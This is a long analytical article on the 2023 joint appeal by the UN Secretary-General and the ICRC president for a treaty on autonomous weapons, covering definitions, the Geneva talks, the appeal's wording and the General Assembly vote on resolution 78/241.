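# The 2023 UN and Red Cross appeal for a treaty on autonomous weapons

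## Autonomous weapons and the state of the talks in October 2023

On 5 October 2023, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly asked governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapon systems and conclude it by 2026. Diplomats had been discussing these weapons in Geneva for more than nine years but had not agreed on any binding rules, and they still disagreed about which weapons the discussion covered.

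### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, Guterres and Spoljaric defined an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force without human intervention. The ICRC (2021) had used almost the same words in a position paper that also explained how such weapons work. After a person switches on or launches the weapon, its software compares sensor readings with a "target profile", a set of technical indicators that represent a type of target, such as the signal of a military radar. The weapon fires when something fits the profile, and the user may not know when or where it will strike. The ICRC therefore considers a weapon autonomous if no person chose the specific target.

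By this test, a warship's defensive gun that shoots down incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon, because the crew turns it on and the system picks out each missile. A loitering munition in autonomous mode also meets the test. It is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Some analysts also class landmines as a crude early form of autonomous weapon.

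Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons under the definition. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* carried a photograph of a Royal Air Force Reaper, a large armed drone, but a Reaper's crew on the ground watches the video, chooses the target and releases the weapon. Software that only suggests targets also falls outside the definition. Some borders and military bases have remote-controlled sentry guns that pick out people automatically, yet as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, an operator still had to authorise the shot. However, manufacturers had already offered versions of the sentry gun without this human step, and the ICRC pointed out that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could turn many remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones. The definition also depends only on who chose the target, so an operator who approves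 every suggestion within a second or two still formally counts as having chosen it.

According to the ICRC, armed forces want such weapons because they react faster than people, can deny an area to an enemy without soldiers in it, keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and let one operator field many of them. In 2021 most were still used only against missiles, aircraft, ships, radars or vehicles, for short periods, away from civilians, and with a supervisor who could switch them off. The ICRC knew of none in use against people except landmines.

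Governments never agreed on this definition or any other. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's review of the Geneva talks up to 2019, found general agreement that the discussion should focus on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and that no clear line divides semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. Russia wanted the talks to cover future weapons with advanced artificial intelligence and exclude existing ones. India suggested that the capacity to learn or to redefine a mission should be a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, which Costa Rica and Peru thought too restrictive. A treaty based on the ICRC's definition would regulate weapons that navies already own, whereas Russia's approach would limit it to weapons that hardly anyone had yet built.

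### The two signatories

Neither Guterres nor Spoljaric can make law or bind a state. As Secretary-General, Guterres runs the UN Secretariat, which serves the member states, and he can propose, warn and convene. Spoljaric's organisation, the ICRC, is not a UN body. It dates from 1863 and traces the Geneva Conventions to its own work (ICRC, 2021). The Conventions are the core treaties of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the means of war. States have long let the ICRC do preparatory work on new rules in this field, and its delegates attend the Geneva talks, but governments make the decisions there.

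The ICRC still has influence. When it published its position in 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to "take their cues from the ICRC".

Joint appeals by the holders of these two offices are rare. The first joint warning came on 31 October 2015, when their predecessors, Ban Ki-moon and Peter Maurer, spoke out about the suffering of civilians in war, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in Switzerland, 30 October-1 November*. In 2019, Guterres and Maurer used *Explosive weapons in cities* to ask armies to stop using bombs and shells with wide-area effects in populated places. They also backed a political declaration, which states endorse without legal obligation. The 2023 appeal went further by calling for a treaty by a set date.

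### How the Geneva convention works

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had 126 member states in July 2023. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the CCW consists of a framework convention, which holds the general provisions, and separate protocols, which hold the bans and limits. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after fighting. Members can add more protocols, which made the CCW seem a suitable place for rules on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty on these weapons often cite the protocol on blinding lasers, because states adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used the weapon.

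Members review the convention about every five years at a Review Conference, which sets new mandates. Between those conferences, a Group of Governmental Experts handled the work on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations and is open to all members. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the group's instructions, which require it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. Even the choice of a chair needed consensus, through a written procedure in which silence counts as assent.

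Consensus here means that a text passes only if no member objects. If a delegation rejects a sentence in the chair's draft, either the sentence is removed or the whole report fails. In 2019, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount, the United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's final report, although most states used the term and earlier reports had contained it. Any member can also block the start of negotiations. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch reported in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that a handful of major military powers, notably Russia, had repeatedly blocked proposals to start negotiations since 2021. Both campaign for a treaty, but their account of the rule matches the group's own mandate.

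The convention allows negotiations on a new protocol to begin without unanimity. Any member may propose a protocol, and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty, notes that a majority of members can then call a negotiating conference open to all states. The talks on autonomous weapons took place in the expert group instead.

### What the talks had produced by 2023

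Informal discussions began in May 2014. In 2016 members agreed to set up the expert group, which started work in 2017 with a deliberately loose mandate to explore "possible recommendations on options". Its main product was a list of guiding principles. The group listed ten "possible" principles in 2018, then expanded the list to eleven and dropped the word "possible" in 2019.

States affirmed in those principles that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. They also affirmed that humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that the interaction between humans and machines should keep any use within the law. They wanted the weapons to operate under a responsible human chain of command, and they repeated the duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. They said developers and buyers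 should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and make risk assessment part of design and testing. States also agreed to consider how the technology might help armies obey the law, to avoid describing it as if it were human, not to hamper peaceful uses, and to treat the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject.

Much of this list restated duties that states already had. The only principle added in 2019 concerned human-machine interaction, and it did not specify how much human involvement the law requires because delegations could not agree. Article 36 (2019), a British group that works on weapons and civilian harm, noted that France and Germany were nonetheless presenting the list elsewhere as a "political declaration". The Arms Control Association reported that the CCW's members endorsed the principles in November 2019 but could not agree to begin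 work on a legal instrument.

The Review Conference of December 2021 extended the group's mandate and told it to consider possible measures, with the existing protocols as one example. In 2022, eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft sixth protocol, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea offered principles and good practices. The group also recorded the view that no further legal measures were needed. At its July session, it discussed the proposals on the first two days and spent the rest of the week on the wording of its report. Its substantive conclusions, about a paragraph long, were that a state answers for unlawful acts involving such weapons and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must obey the law of war. It recommended that the talks continue. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records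 two more sessions, in March and May 2023, after which the group was still reporting on how to characterise the weapons.

The talks made some progress over the decade. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw a consensus by 2019 that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, and by 2022 many governments had come to support a two-part approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. However, the group had no mandate to turn these positions into law.

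### The ICRC's position of May 2021

Much of the detail in the two-part approach comes from the ICRC. Since 2015 the organisation had urged states to agree on limits, while leaving open whether these should be law or policy. On 12 May 2021 it backed new binding rules and made three recommendations.

The ICRC first asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The argument rests on existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited. A commander who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot limit its effects or explain afterwards why it hit one person and not another. The ICRC singled out machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, because even the developers may struggle to explain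 the result and the software may keep changing during use. By this reasoning, some unpredictable autonomous weapons are already illegal, and a treaty would make clear which ones.

The ICRC's second recommendation was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is protected from attack, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Whether a person may be attacked therefore depends on conduct and intent, and can change between a weapon's launch and its strike. The ICRC doubted that anyone could write these distinctions into a target profile. It also argued on ethical grounds that a decision to kill requires a human who deliberates and may hold back even when the law would permit the shot. It cited as a precedent the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which victims also trigger.

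The ICRC proposed restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. Their targets would be limited to military objectives by nature, such as warships or military radars, since a civilian car can fit a profile meant for a military jeep. The ICRC also proposed limiting how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon may operate, barring it from places where civilians are present, and requiring a human supervisor able to step in and switch it off. Armed forces were already following most of these limits, which made them easier to defend as practical.

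Russia and the United States had argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law, for instance by being more precise. The ICRC replied that the proper comparison is between people who choose the targets of their weapons and people who do not, and that the second group knows less about what it will hit. That is a fair correction to talk of machines outperforming humans, but it doesn't settle which makes fewer mistakes. A weapon with good sensors might still make fewer than a frightened crew, and the ICRC offered no error rates either way. Scharre expected that if the recommendations caught on, states would argue over what "unpredictable" means.

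### Guterres's target of 2026

Guterres had told the expert group in March 2019 that machines able to kill without human involvement were unacceptable. In July 2023 he issued the United Nations policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* as one of his contributions to a summit planned for 2024. *A New Agenda for Peace* recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026, the year the CCW's next Review Conference was due. The instrument would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Guterres also announced the 2026 target in a briefing on artificial intelligence, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN.

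Guterres's position differs slightly from the ICRC's. The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon aimed at people, supervised or not. Guterres based his recommended ban on the absence of human control and the impossibility of lawful use, so a supervised anti-personnel weapon might not be covered, although in the same passage he called for a prohibition on machines that take lives without human involvement. His brief was advisory, and he wrote in it that member states carry the primary responsibility for peace and security.

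### From October 2022 to October 2023

With the Geneva talks stalled, governments that wanted rules began to pursue them elsewhere. On 21 October 2022 Austria read out the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, the disarmament committee in which every UN member has a vote. The statement called for "internationally agreed rules and limits" and said views were converging on the two-part approach. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but not Russia, China, India or Israel. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* called it the largest cross-regional statement on the issue in any UN discussion.

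The joint statement won broad support by stopping short of a call for a treaty. Article 36 observed in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* that Austria had sought common ground and left the contentious issues unresolved. Kimball (2022) reported in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the American, British and French delegations then expressed support for the work in Geneva, and that the United States, like Russia, had resisted a binding agreement there.

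In February 2023 the two camps set out their alternatives within days of each other. On 16 February the United States proposed a non-binding declaration on responsible military uses of artificial intelligence, and the Netherlands closed a conference in The Hague with a call to action that 57 countries endorsed. On 24 February, in Costa Rica, Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Belén Communiqué, which committed them to promoting the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) put their number at 33 and stressed that some of the Caribbean states had no seat in the CCW. Spoljaric addressed the Costa Rica meeting, and on 26 April she called for a binding instrument again at a conference in Luxembourg (Spoljaric, *ICRC President calls for new, binding international constraints*, 2023).

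Caribbean governments went further on 6 September in Port of Spain. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* reports that members of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, undertook to work towards a treaty banning both uncontrollable autonomous weapons and those designed or used against people. These bans are very close to the ICRC's list. The members also encouraged work in the General Assembly, where one objection cannot stop a vote. Docherty and Wareham had argued for negotiating outside the CCW altogether, as like-minded states had done for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The drawback is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the governments blocking talks in Geneva were among those building the weapons.

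The First Committee opened its 2023 session in the week of the appeal. By the day after the appeal, Human Rights Watch (2023) counted 100 states on record in favour of negotiating a treaty, and Austria had put forward a draft resolution with at least ten co-sponsors. The draft provided for all states to submit their views on autonomous weapons, and the committee was due to vote on it at the end of October.

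## What the appeal asked for and how it argued

In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, an appeal of about 600 words, Guterres and Spoljaric began with the dangers of autonomous weapons, named a kind they wanted banned, proposed limits on the rest, and ended with the case for new law and a deadline. Most of the wording is plain, but the passages on machine learning and on weapons that target people are hard to interpret, and the scope of the proposed ban depends on both.

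### The dangers

Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the spread of autonomous weapons could change how wars are fought and add to instability and international tension. If leaders believe that a weapon puts fewer soldiers and civilians at risk, they may be more willing to use force, and may escalate a conflict without meaning to. This argument depends on what leaders believe, so it holds even if the weapons prove no safer. But it also applies to remotely piloted drones, which the appeal does not cover, because they keep their crews out of danger too. The proposed limits would not remove the problem either, because a weapon that met all of them would still reduce the risk to soldiers.

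Guterres and Spoljaric also objected on moral grounds, writing that humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions and calling the autonomous targeting of people by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". They gave no argument for this position in the appeal, but the ICRC has since said in a Q&A that such weapons would reduce people to data points, and that only humans can understand the value of a life.

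Finally, they pointed out that robotics and artificial intelligence were becoming easier to obtain, and that scientists and industry leaders behind these technologies had also warned of the dangers. They did not name these experts or say what the experts wanted done.

### Weapons with unpredictable effects

Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Read literally, this could cover every autonomous weapon. The ICRC's 2019 technical report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* calls a system predictable in the narrow sense if a person knows how it carries out its task, and in the broad sense if they know what will happen after switching it on in a particular place. A landmine is highly predictable in the narrow sense, since it explodes under anything above a certain weight, but nobody knows who will step on it. The user of a radar-hunting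 loitering munition knows what signal it will attack, but not which radar, or whether civilians are nearby. The ICRC concluded that autonomous weapons in general are unpredictable in the broad sense.

A workable ban therefore needs a threshold. The ICRC's 2021 formula had one, because it covered weapons whose effects a user cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Guterres and Spoljaric left out "sufficiently". They must have had some threshold in mind, since they also proposed limits on other autonomous weapons, but they did not say what it was.

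It would be difficult to agree on how predictable a weapon must be. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference*, observed that the answer is likely to vary with the decision-maker and the military objective, and doubted that a focus on predictability would prevent much harm. Arguably, some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars came from attacks that people had planned meticulously, with software that did exactly what they asked. That is a good reason not to expect too much of the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but such weapons would still be dangerous.

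### "Software which writes itself"

The appeal's only example of an unpredictable weapon is an autonomous weapon controlled by machine learning. Guterres and Spoljaric described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and called its use to control weapons unacceptably dangerous. Because the example directly follows the call for a ban, readers took it as part of the ban. An AFP report, The Malaysian Insight's *UN, Red Cross want bans, curbs on killer robots* (2023), described it that way, as did the legal scholar Yuval Shany in *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate*.

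The description is partly right. In ordinary software, developers write the rules. An air-defence system, for instance, fires when an object's speed and path fall within ranges its developers set. In machine learning, developers instead write a training procedure and supply examples. To build an image classifier, they might label thousands of pictures "tank", "truck" or "bus". The model is a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers, often millions, to turn a picture's pixels into a score for each label. During training, a program compares these scores with the correct label, works out how to change each number to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It then repeats this with more pictures. After many rounds, the model labels most pictures correctly. Nobody has written a rule for recognising a tank, and it is very hard to extract one from the numbers.

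People choose the pictures, the labels, the measure of error and when to stop training. Training changes the numbers in the model and normally leaves the surrounding program unchanged. Developers can also freeze the model before anyone uses it, and then the same picture will normally produce the same scores every time. The ICRC noted in 2019 that most civilian applications stop training before deployment, because learning during use leads to more errors. It cited a chatbot that kept learning from its users and soon produced extremist statements.

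The phrase "software which writes itself" better describes a weapon that keeps learning in the field. Such a weapon could change after lawyers have approved it and a commander has launched it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper, treats this as a particular concern and says states must review a weapon again if learning alters how it selects or attacks targets.

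A frozen model can still fail in ways that its developers did not foresee. They may know that it gets right 95 of every 100 pictures that they kept out of the training set, but that rate is a guide only to similar pictures, and they can't tell which ones it will get wrong in the field. A battlefield has smoke, snow, wrecks and camouflage, and nobody can test every combination. The model may also have learned to rely on the wrong cue. The ICRC's 2019 report gave the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which might miss a cat anywhere else or label a chair as a cat. Enemies will try to cause such errors deliberately. Researchers have shown that a few small stickers on a stop sign can make the image recognition used in self-driving cars mistake it for a speed limit sign. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) called image-recognition algorithms "brittle" for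 this kind of reason.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an error. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that an operator can catch the mistake if the classifier only labels objects, whereas the same classifier in an autonomous weapon can cause a mistaken attack. This supports the concern behind the passage, but not the claim that the software writes itself.

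Published criticism has mostly addressed the wider debate. In *Regulating autonomous and AI-enabled weapon systems*, Wood (2024) argued that critics exaggerate what autonomous weapons can do in order to create fear, and elsewhere understate it to make the weapons look incompetent. The charge of exaggeration fits the phrase "writes itself" fairly well. Conroy agreed that machine-learning systems can be very unreliable, but said that careful design can make an autonomous weapon highly reliable within a narrow range of tasks. Conroy's example, a ship's close-in defensive gun, is weak evidence about machine learning because air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software, according to the ICRC.

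The ICRC has become more careful in its wording. In 2026 it said that a weapon was "more likely" to be unpredictable if it used "non-deterministic forms of AI", and the renewed appeal that August omitted the sentence on machine learning. But a frozen classifier is normally deterministic in the usual technical sense, since the same input gives the same output, so a ban worded this way might not cover the systems that worry the ICRC.

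### Limits on all other autonomous weapons

For autonomous weapons outside the ban, Guterres and Spoljaric proposed limiting where, when and for how long they could be used, what kinds of targets they could strike, and how much force they could use. They also wanted a person to be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

These limits are meant to compensate for the user not choosing the specific target. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must make sure beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike. That is easier when the weapon is active for an hour rather than a week, and on the open sea rather than in a town. The kind of target matters because some objects are military targets only part of the time. An enemy submarine is a military target throughout, and a merchant ship is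 unlikely to match its signature. A utility truck is a target only while soldiers are using it, and civilians fleeing the same area may be driving the same model.

A human supervisor can catch problems the commander didn't foresee, but only with enough time to act. The ICRC's 2019 report suggested designing weapons so that they always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before they fire. However, a gun that defends a ship against fast missiles may give the operator only seconds.

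Guterres and Spoljaric named the kinds of limit without saying how strict each should be. In 2021 the ICRC had suggested restricting targets to military objectives by nature and restricting use to places without civilians, but the appeal includes neither condition. Its limits are meant to ensure that the weapons comply with the law and are ethically acceptable. Governments could agree on that purpose and still disagree about whether a weapon may seek out and attack trucks near a village.

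### Why existing law was not enough

Guterres and Spoljaric acknowledged that international humanitarian law already prohibits some weapons and restricts the use of all others. They argued that without a specific treaty, states can hold different views about how these general rules apply to autonomous weapons.

They gave no examples, but the ICRC's legal paper has several. One is disagreement over when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must judge all the possible strikes at that point. On another view, the attack begins only when something triggers the weapon, by which time there may be nobody making a judgement. States have also long disagreed about whether to weigh civilian harm against the military gain from a single strike or from the whole attack, which matters for a weapon that can strike many times. Canada and the United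 States treat a white flag as an offer to negotiate, whereas Belgium and France treat it as surrender, so their programmers might write different instructions for the same gesture.

According to the appeal, new rules would "clarify and strengthen" existing law. A government satisfied with the present law might agree to clarify it, since that means writing down what the law already requires, but strengthening it would mean giving up something that is still permitted. The ban on unpredictable weapons is largely a clarification, if the ICRC is right that they are already illegal. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, but that is a weaker claim than saying current law forbids every use.

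Guterres and Spoljaric also presented the treaty as a preventive measure. In support of this, the ICRC's legal paper notes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their rivals do, whereas the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets came before armies had used them widely.

Shany agreed that states rarely give up useful weapons, but thought that the focus on autonomous weapons drew attention away from military AI already in use. His main example was the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets to human operators. A former Israeli chief of staff said that it produced about 100 targets a day in Gaza in May 2021, when analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. The Gospel falls outside the appeal's definition, although human control may be a formality at such speeds. This is a serious gap, because the appeal put so much emphasis on human control.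 But Shany also doubted that states would accept similar limits on these systems, because many armed forces now depend on them. A broader appeal would therefore probably have met even more resistance.

### The 2026 deadline

The appeal ends by asking world leaders to launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported this deadline correctly on the day of the appeal, but some accounts treat 2026 as the year for starting the talks. The mistake is understandable, because in August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric were still asking states to begin.

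Even if the deadline ran to the end of 2026, governments had little more than three years to open negotiations, agree on a text and adopt it. Guterres and Spoljaric credited the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly with laying the foundation, but did not say where the negotiations should take place. Governments that had given up on consensus in Geneva could therefore cite the appeal as readily as those that wanted to keep working there.

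### Does the appeal ban weapons that target people?

Guterres and Spoljaric asked for a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on "all other types." UN News made this harder to follow by moving the sentence about "all other" autonomous weapons ahead of any explanation of which ones would be banned.

It is less clear whether they asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Right after the sentence about the moral line, they wrote that international law should prohibit machines with the "power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". Taken literally, this could include nearly any lethal autonomous weapon, since they define autonomous weapons as working without human intervention. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters that even defensive weapons on ships have caused casualties among combatants (United Nations, *UN Geneva press briefing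 chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service*, 2026). But if the ban covered such defensive weapons too, hardly any autonomous weapons would be left to restrict.

On a narrower reading, the moral line against machines targeting people is only a principle, and the ban applies only to unpredictable weapons. The order of the text supports this reading, since Guterres and Spoljaric introduced the ban with the words "This means prohibiting" and then moved directly to "all other types". Shany's summary of the appeal lists human control, a ban on unpredictable weapons and restrictions on the rest, but no separate ban on targeting people.

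The most likely meaning lies between these two. "Should be prohibited by international law" is a demand as well as a moral observation, and it follows a sentence about targeting humans. The ICRC had also sought a separate ban on weapons that target humans since 2021, and Gisel confirmed in 2026 that the proposed prohibitions covered both unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons. Governments reading the appeal in 2023 had only its text, though, because Gisel's explanation came almost three years later.

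The ICRC's 2021 formula avoids most of these problems. It would ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". The test is what the weapon attacks, so nobody has to decide whether a supervisor with an off switch counts as "human involvement", or whether a machine has "discretion". In a later legal paper, the ICRC insists that the decision to attack is always a human one, which fits poorly with the idea of machines that have discretion to kill.

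### Three imagined weapons

Suppose a navy mounts an automatic gun on a ship to shoot down missiles. Its radar measures the speed and path of approaching objects, and its software fires at those within a fixed range. The rules are known in advance, the targets are missiles, and the crew can switch the gun off. The appeal would allow the gun, subject to limits that the navy probably observes already, such as activating it only during an attack and away from civilian air routes. It would be banned only under the most literal reading of the appeal's sentence about taking lives.

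Suppose an army builds a drone to hunt vehicles. Its developers train an image classifier on pictures of tanks and military trucks, then stop training it and install it. The drone searches a stretch of road for an hour and attacks anything the classifier scores highly enough. If "controlled by machine learning algorithms" includes a classifier that picks the target, the appeal would ban this drone. The army could reply that ordinary code flies the drone and releases the weapon, and that the classifier has performed well in tests. Its case would be stronger if the drone attacked only tanks, in a desert without civilians, under supervision. Under the ICRC's 2021 formula, the army could try to show that it understood the drone's effects sufficiently. The 2023 sentence on machine learning makes no such exception, even though limits on place, time and targets would be useful for exactly this kind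 of weapon. Two governments could support the appeal and still disagree about whether the drone was legal. The deaths of a tank's crew would not settle that disagreement, because Gisel described anti-personnel weapons as those that specifically target human beings rather than objects.

A final example is a drone that hunts people by simple rules, attacking any warm, moving shape of human size. The sentence about machine learning does not apply, because the drone uses none. Its sensors might not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one raising it to fire. On the most likely reading, the appeal would ban the drone because it targets people without human involvement. If the moral line is only a principle, the ban might not cover the drone unless its effects were too unpredictable, and negotiators would have to use the limits on targets to rule out attacks on people. An army could also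 assign an operator to watch the video and call off attacks, then argue that a human was involved. The ICRC's formula would ban the drone with or without the operator.

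## The General Assembly votes and the responses of states and campaigners

On 1 November 2023, less than four weeks after the appeal, the General Assembly's First Committee approved Austria's draft resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241, its first on these weapons. The resolution did not call for treaty negotiations, and some of the governments that voted for it told the committee that they did not want to start them yet.

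### Where the draft came from

Austria submitted the draft, known as L.56, on 11 October, six days after the appeal, but Austria and its partners had been preparing it since at least September. WILPF UK's *5 Reasons Why a Resolution at the UNGA is Vital for Progress* (2023), a campaign paper from that month, told readers to expect a resolution at the committee's October session. Diplomats discussed the plan in Geneva on 20 September, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023). Ten other states had signed up as co-sponsors before Austria submitted the text. By then Stop Killer Robots had also issued a question-and-answer sheet, *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), which explained that the resolution would ask the Secretary-General to collect views and would not explicitly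 call for negotiations.

The appeal therefore did not produce the resolution. Guterres and Spoljaric probably timed it for a session at which they knew a vote was coming. They could still have influenced the wording, since consultations continued in New York, but the changes that can be traced moved the text away from what they wanted. Türkiye's delegate thanked the sponsors for amendments that emphasised the role of the Geneva talks. Campaigners had expected the Secretary-General to report "on the way forward", but under the final text he was to reflect "the full range of views received".

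The appeal may also have helped attract support for the draft resolution. The UN General Assembly's entry for the draft lists 27 original sponsors, including Austria, and 16 that joined later. But the sponsors were lobbying for the draft at the same time, so nobody can say how many of the 16 joined because of the appeal.

### What the Assembly decided

In the preamble to its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, but voiced concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, make conflict more likely and spread to armed groups.

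The Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address these concerns, "in particular" through the expert group in Geneva. It asked Guterres to gather the views of member and observer states, invite contributions from the ICRC, other international organisations, civil society, scientists and industry, and report to its 2024 session. It also put autonomous weapons on that session's provisional agenda.

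The resolution includes no ban, no limits on use and no deadline for a treaty. It doesn't mention the appeal either, even in the preamble, which lists four conferences held in 2023, acknowledges the ICRC's contributions to the debate, and recognises Guterres's efforts under his *New Agenda for Peace*. The preamble leaves out that document's recommendation to conclude a treaty by 2026. The sponsors did not explain the omission, but endorsing the date would probably have lost them the votes of the United States and several of its allies. Even a call to negotiate would have been only a recommendation, because the Assembly cannot oblige states to make a treaty.

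### How states voted

In the committee, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

The December vote in the full Assembly was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no, as they had in committee in November. Niger, which had also voted no in November, abstained. So did Madagascar and South Sudan, which had voted yes, and the eight states that had abstained in committee. Yes votes fell from 164 to 152, mostly because of absences. The UN General Assembly's roll call shows 26 members not voting, including five of the resolution's co-sponsors.

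Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, none of which voted yes, were investing heavily in military artificial intelligence to develop autonomous weapons. This investment helps to explain their caution, but the United States, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea voted yes despite also having advanced arms industries.

The committee also voted separately on eleven paragraphs. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the verbatim record of the session, lists how each state voted. The paragraph on Guterres's *New Agenda for Peace* passed by 152 votes to none, with 13 abstentions. Russia abstained rather than voting against it, presumably because the paragraph praised his efforts without repeating his recommendation. Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against inviting the ICRC, campaigners and industry to submit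 their views. South Africa supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the request for a report, which it thought would be expensive and would repeat views that governments had already given in Geneva.

### Who took up the appeal

In its October statement to the committee, the ICRC said that the appeal echoed Guterres's *New Agenda for Peace* and the ICRC's earlier statements.

Several delegations backed the same aims that month. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023), a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, the Holy See welcomed Guterres's recommendation of a treaty by 2026. Kiribati proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target humans, which matches the ICRC's list. Equatorial Guinea, Venezuela, Colombia, Haiti and Palestine also supported new binding law. Some of these governments were speaking about autonomous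 weapons in the committee for the first time. The appeal may have contributed to this, but the coming vote and the regional conferences earlier in the year also gave them reasons to speak. The Holy See and Palestine are observers and could not vote.

None of the seventeen governments that explained their votes on L.56 on 1 November mentioned the appeal. Egypt welcomed the *New Agenda for Peace* instead. South Korea warned that "an arbitrary deadline would not be helpful". This was probably the closest any of them came to answering Guterres and Spoljaric, since the resolution set no date for a treaty.

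Austria had left the demand for a treaty out of the resolution, but it expressly supported the joint call of 5 October in its 2024 submission for the report that the Assembly had requested. It also said that regulating these weapons could be this generation's "Oppenheimer Moment".

### Is existing law enough?

Russia's opposition was the broadest. Its delegate said that international law already applied fully to autonomous weapons and did not need updating. He rejected any treaty on the weapons and any moratorium on developing or using them. Israel also called humanitarian law a sufficient framework, and Türkiye thought existing law would be enough to address concerns about the weapons.

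This answers only part of the appeal. Guterres and Spoljaric accepted that existing law applies, and argued for a treaty because states interpret that law differently. The explanations of vote partly support their argument. Türkiye said that weapons outside meaningful human control conflict with humanitarian law, while Russia did not mention such a requirement. Two governments could both consider the law sufficient and still disagree about whether it permits a particular weapon.

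The United States and Australia came closer to the appeal on this point, saying that states needed to clarify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons before they could negotiate a treaty. Their position implies that the law's application is not yet clear. But this doesn't prove that a treaty is necessary, because states could agree on an interpretation without one. A treaty also wouldn't bind Russia, which had just said that it opposed having one. The case for a treaty is stronger where Guterres and Spoljaric wanted to go beyond existing law, for instance by banning weapons that target people.

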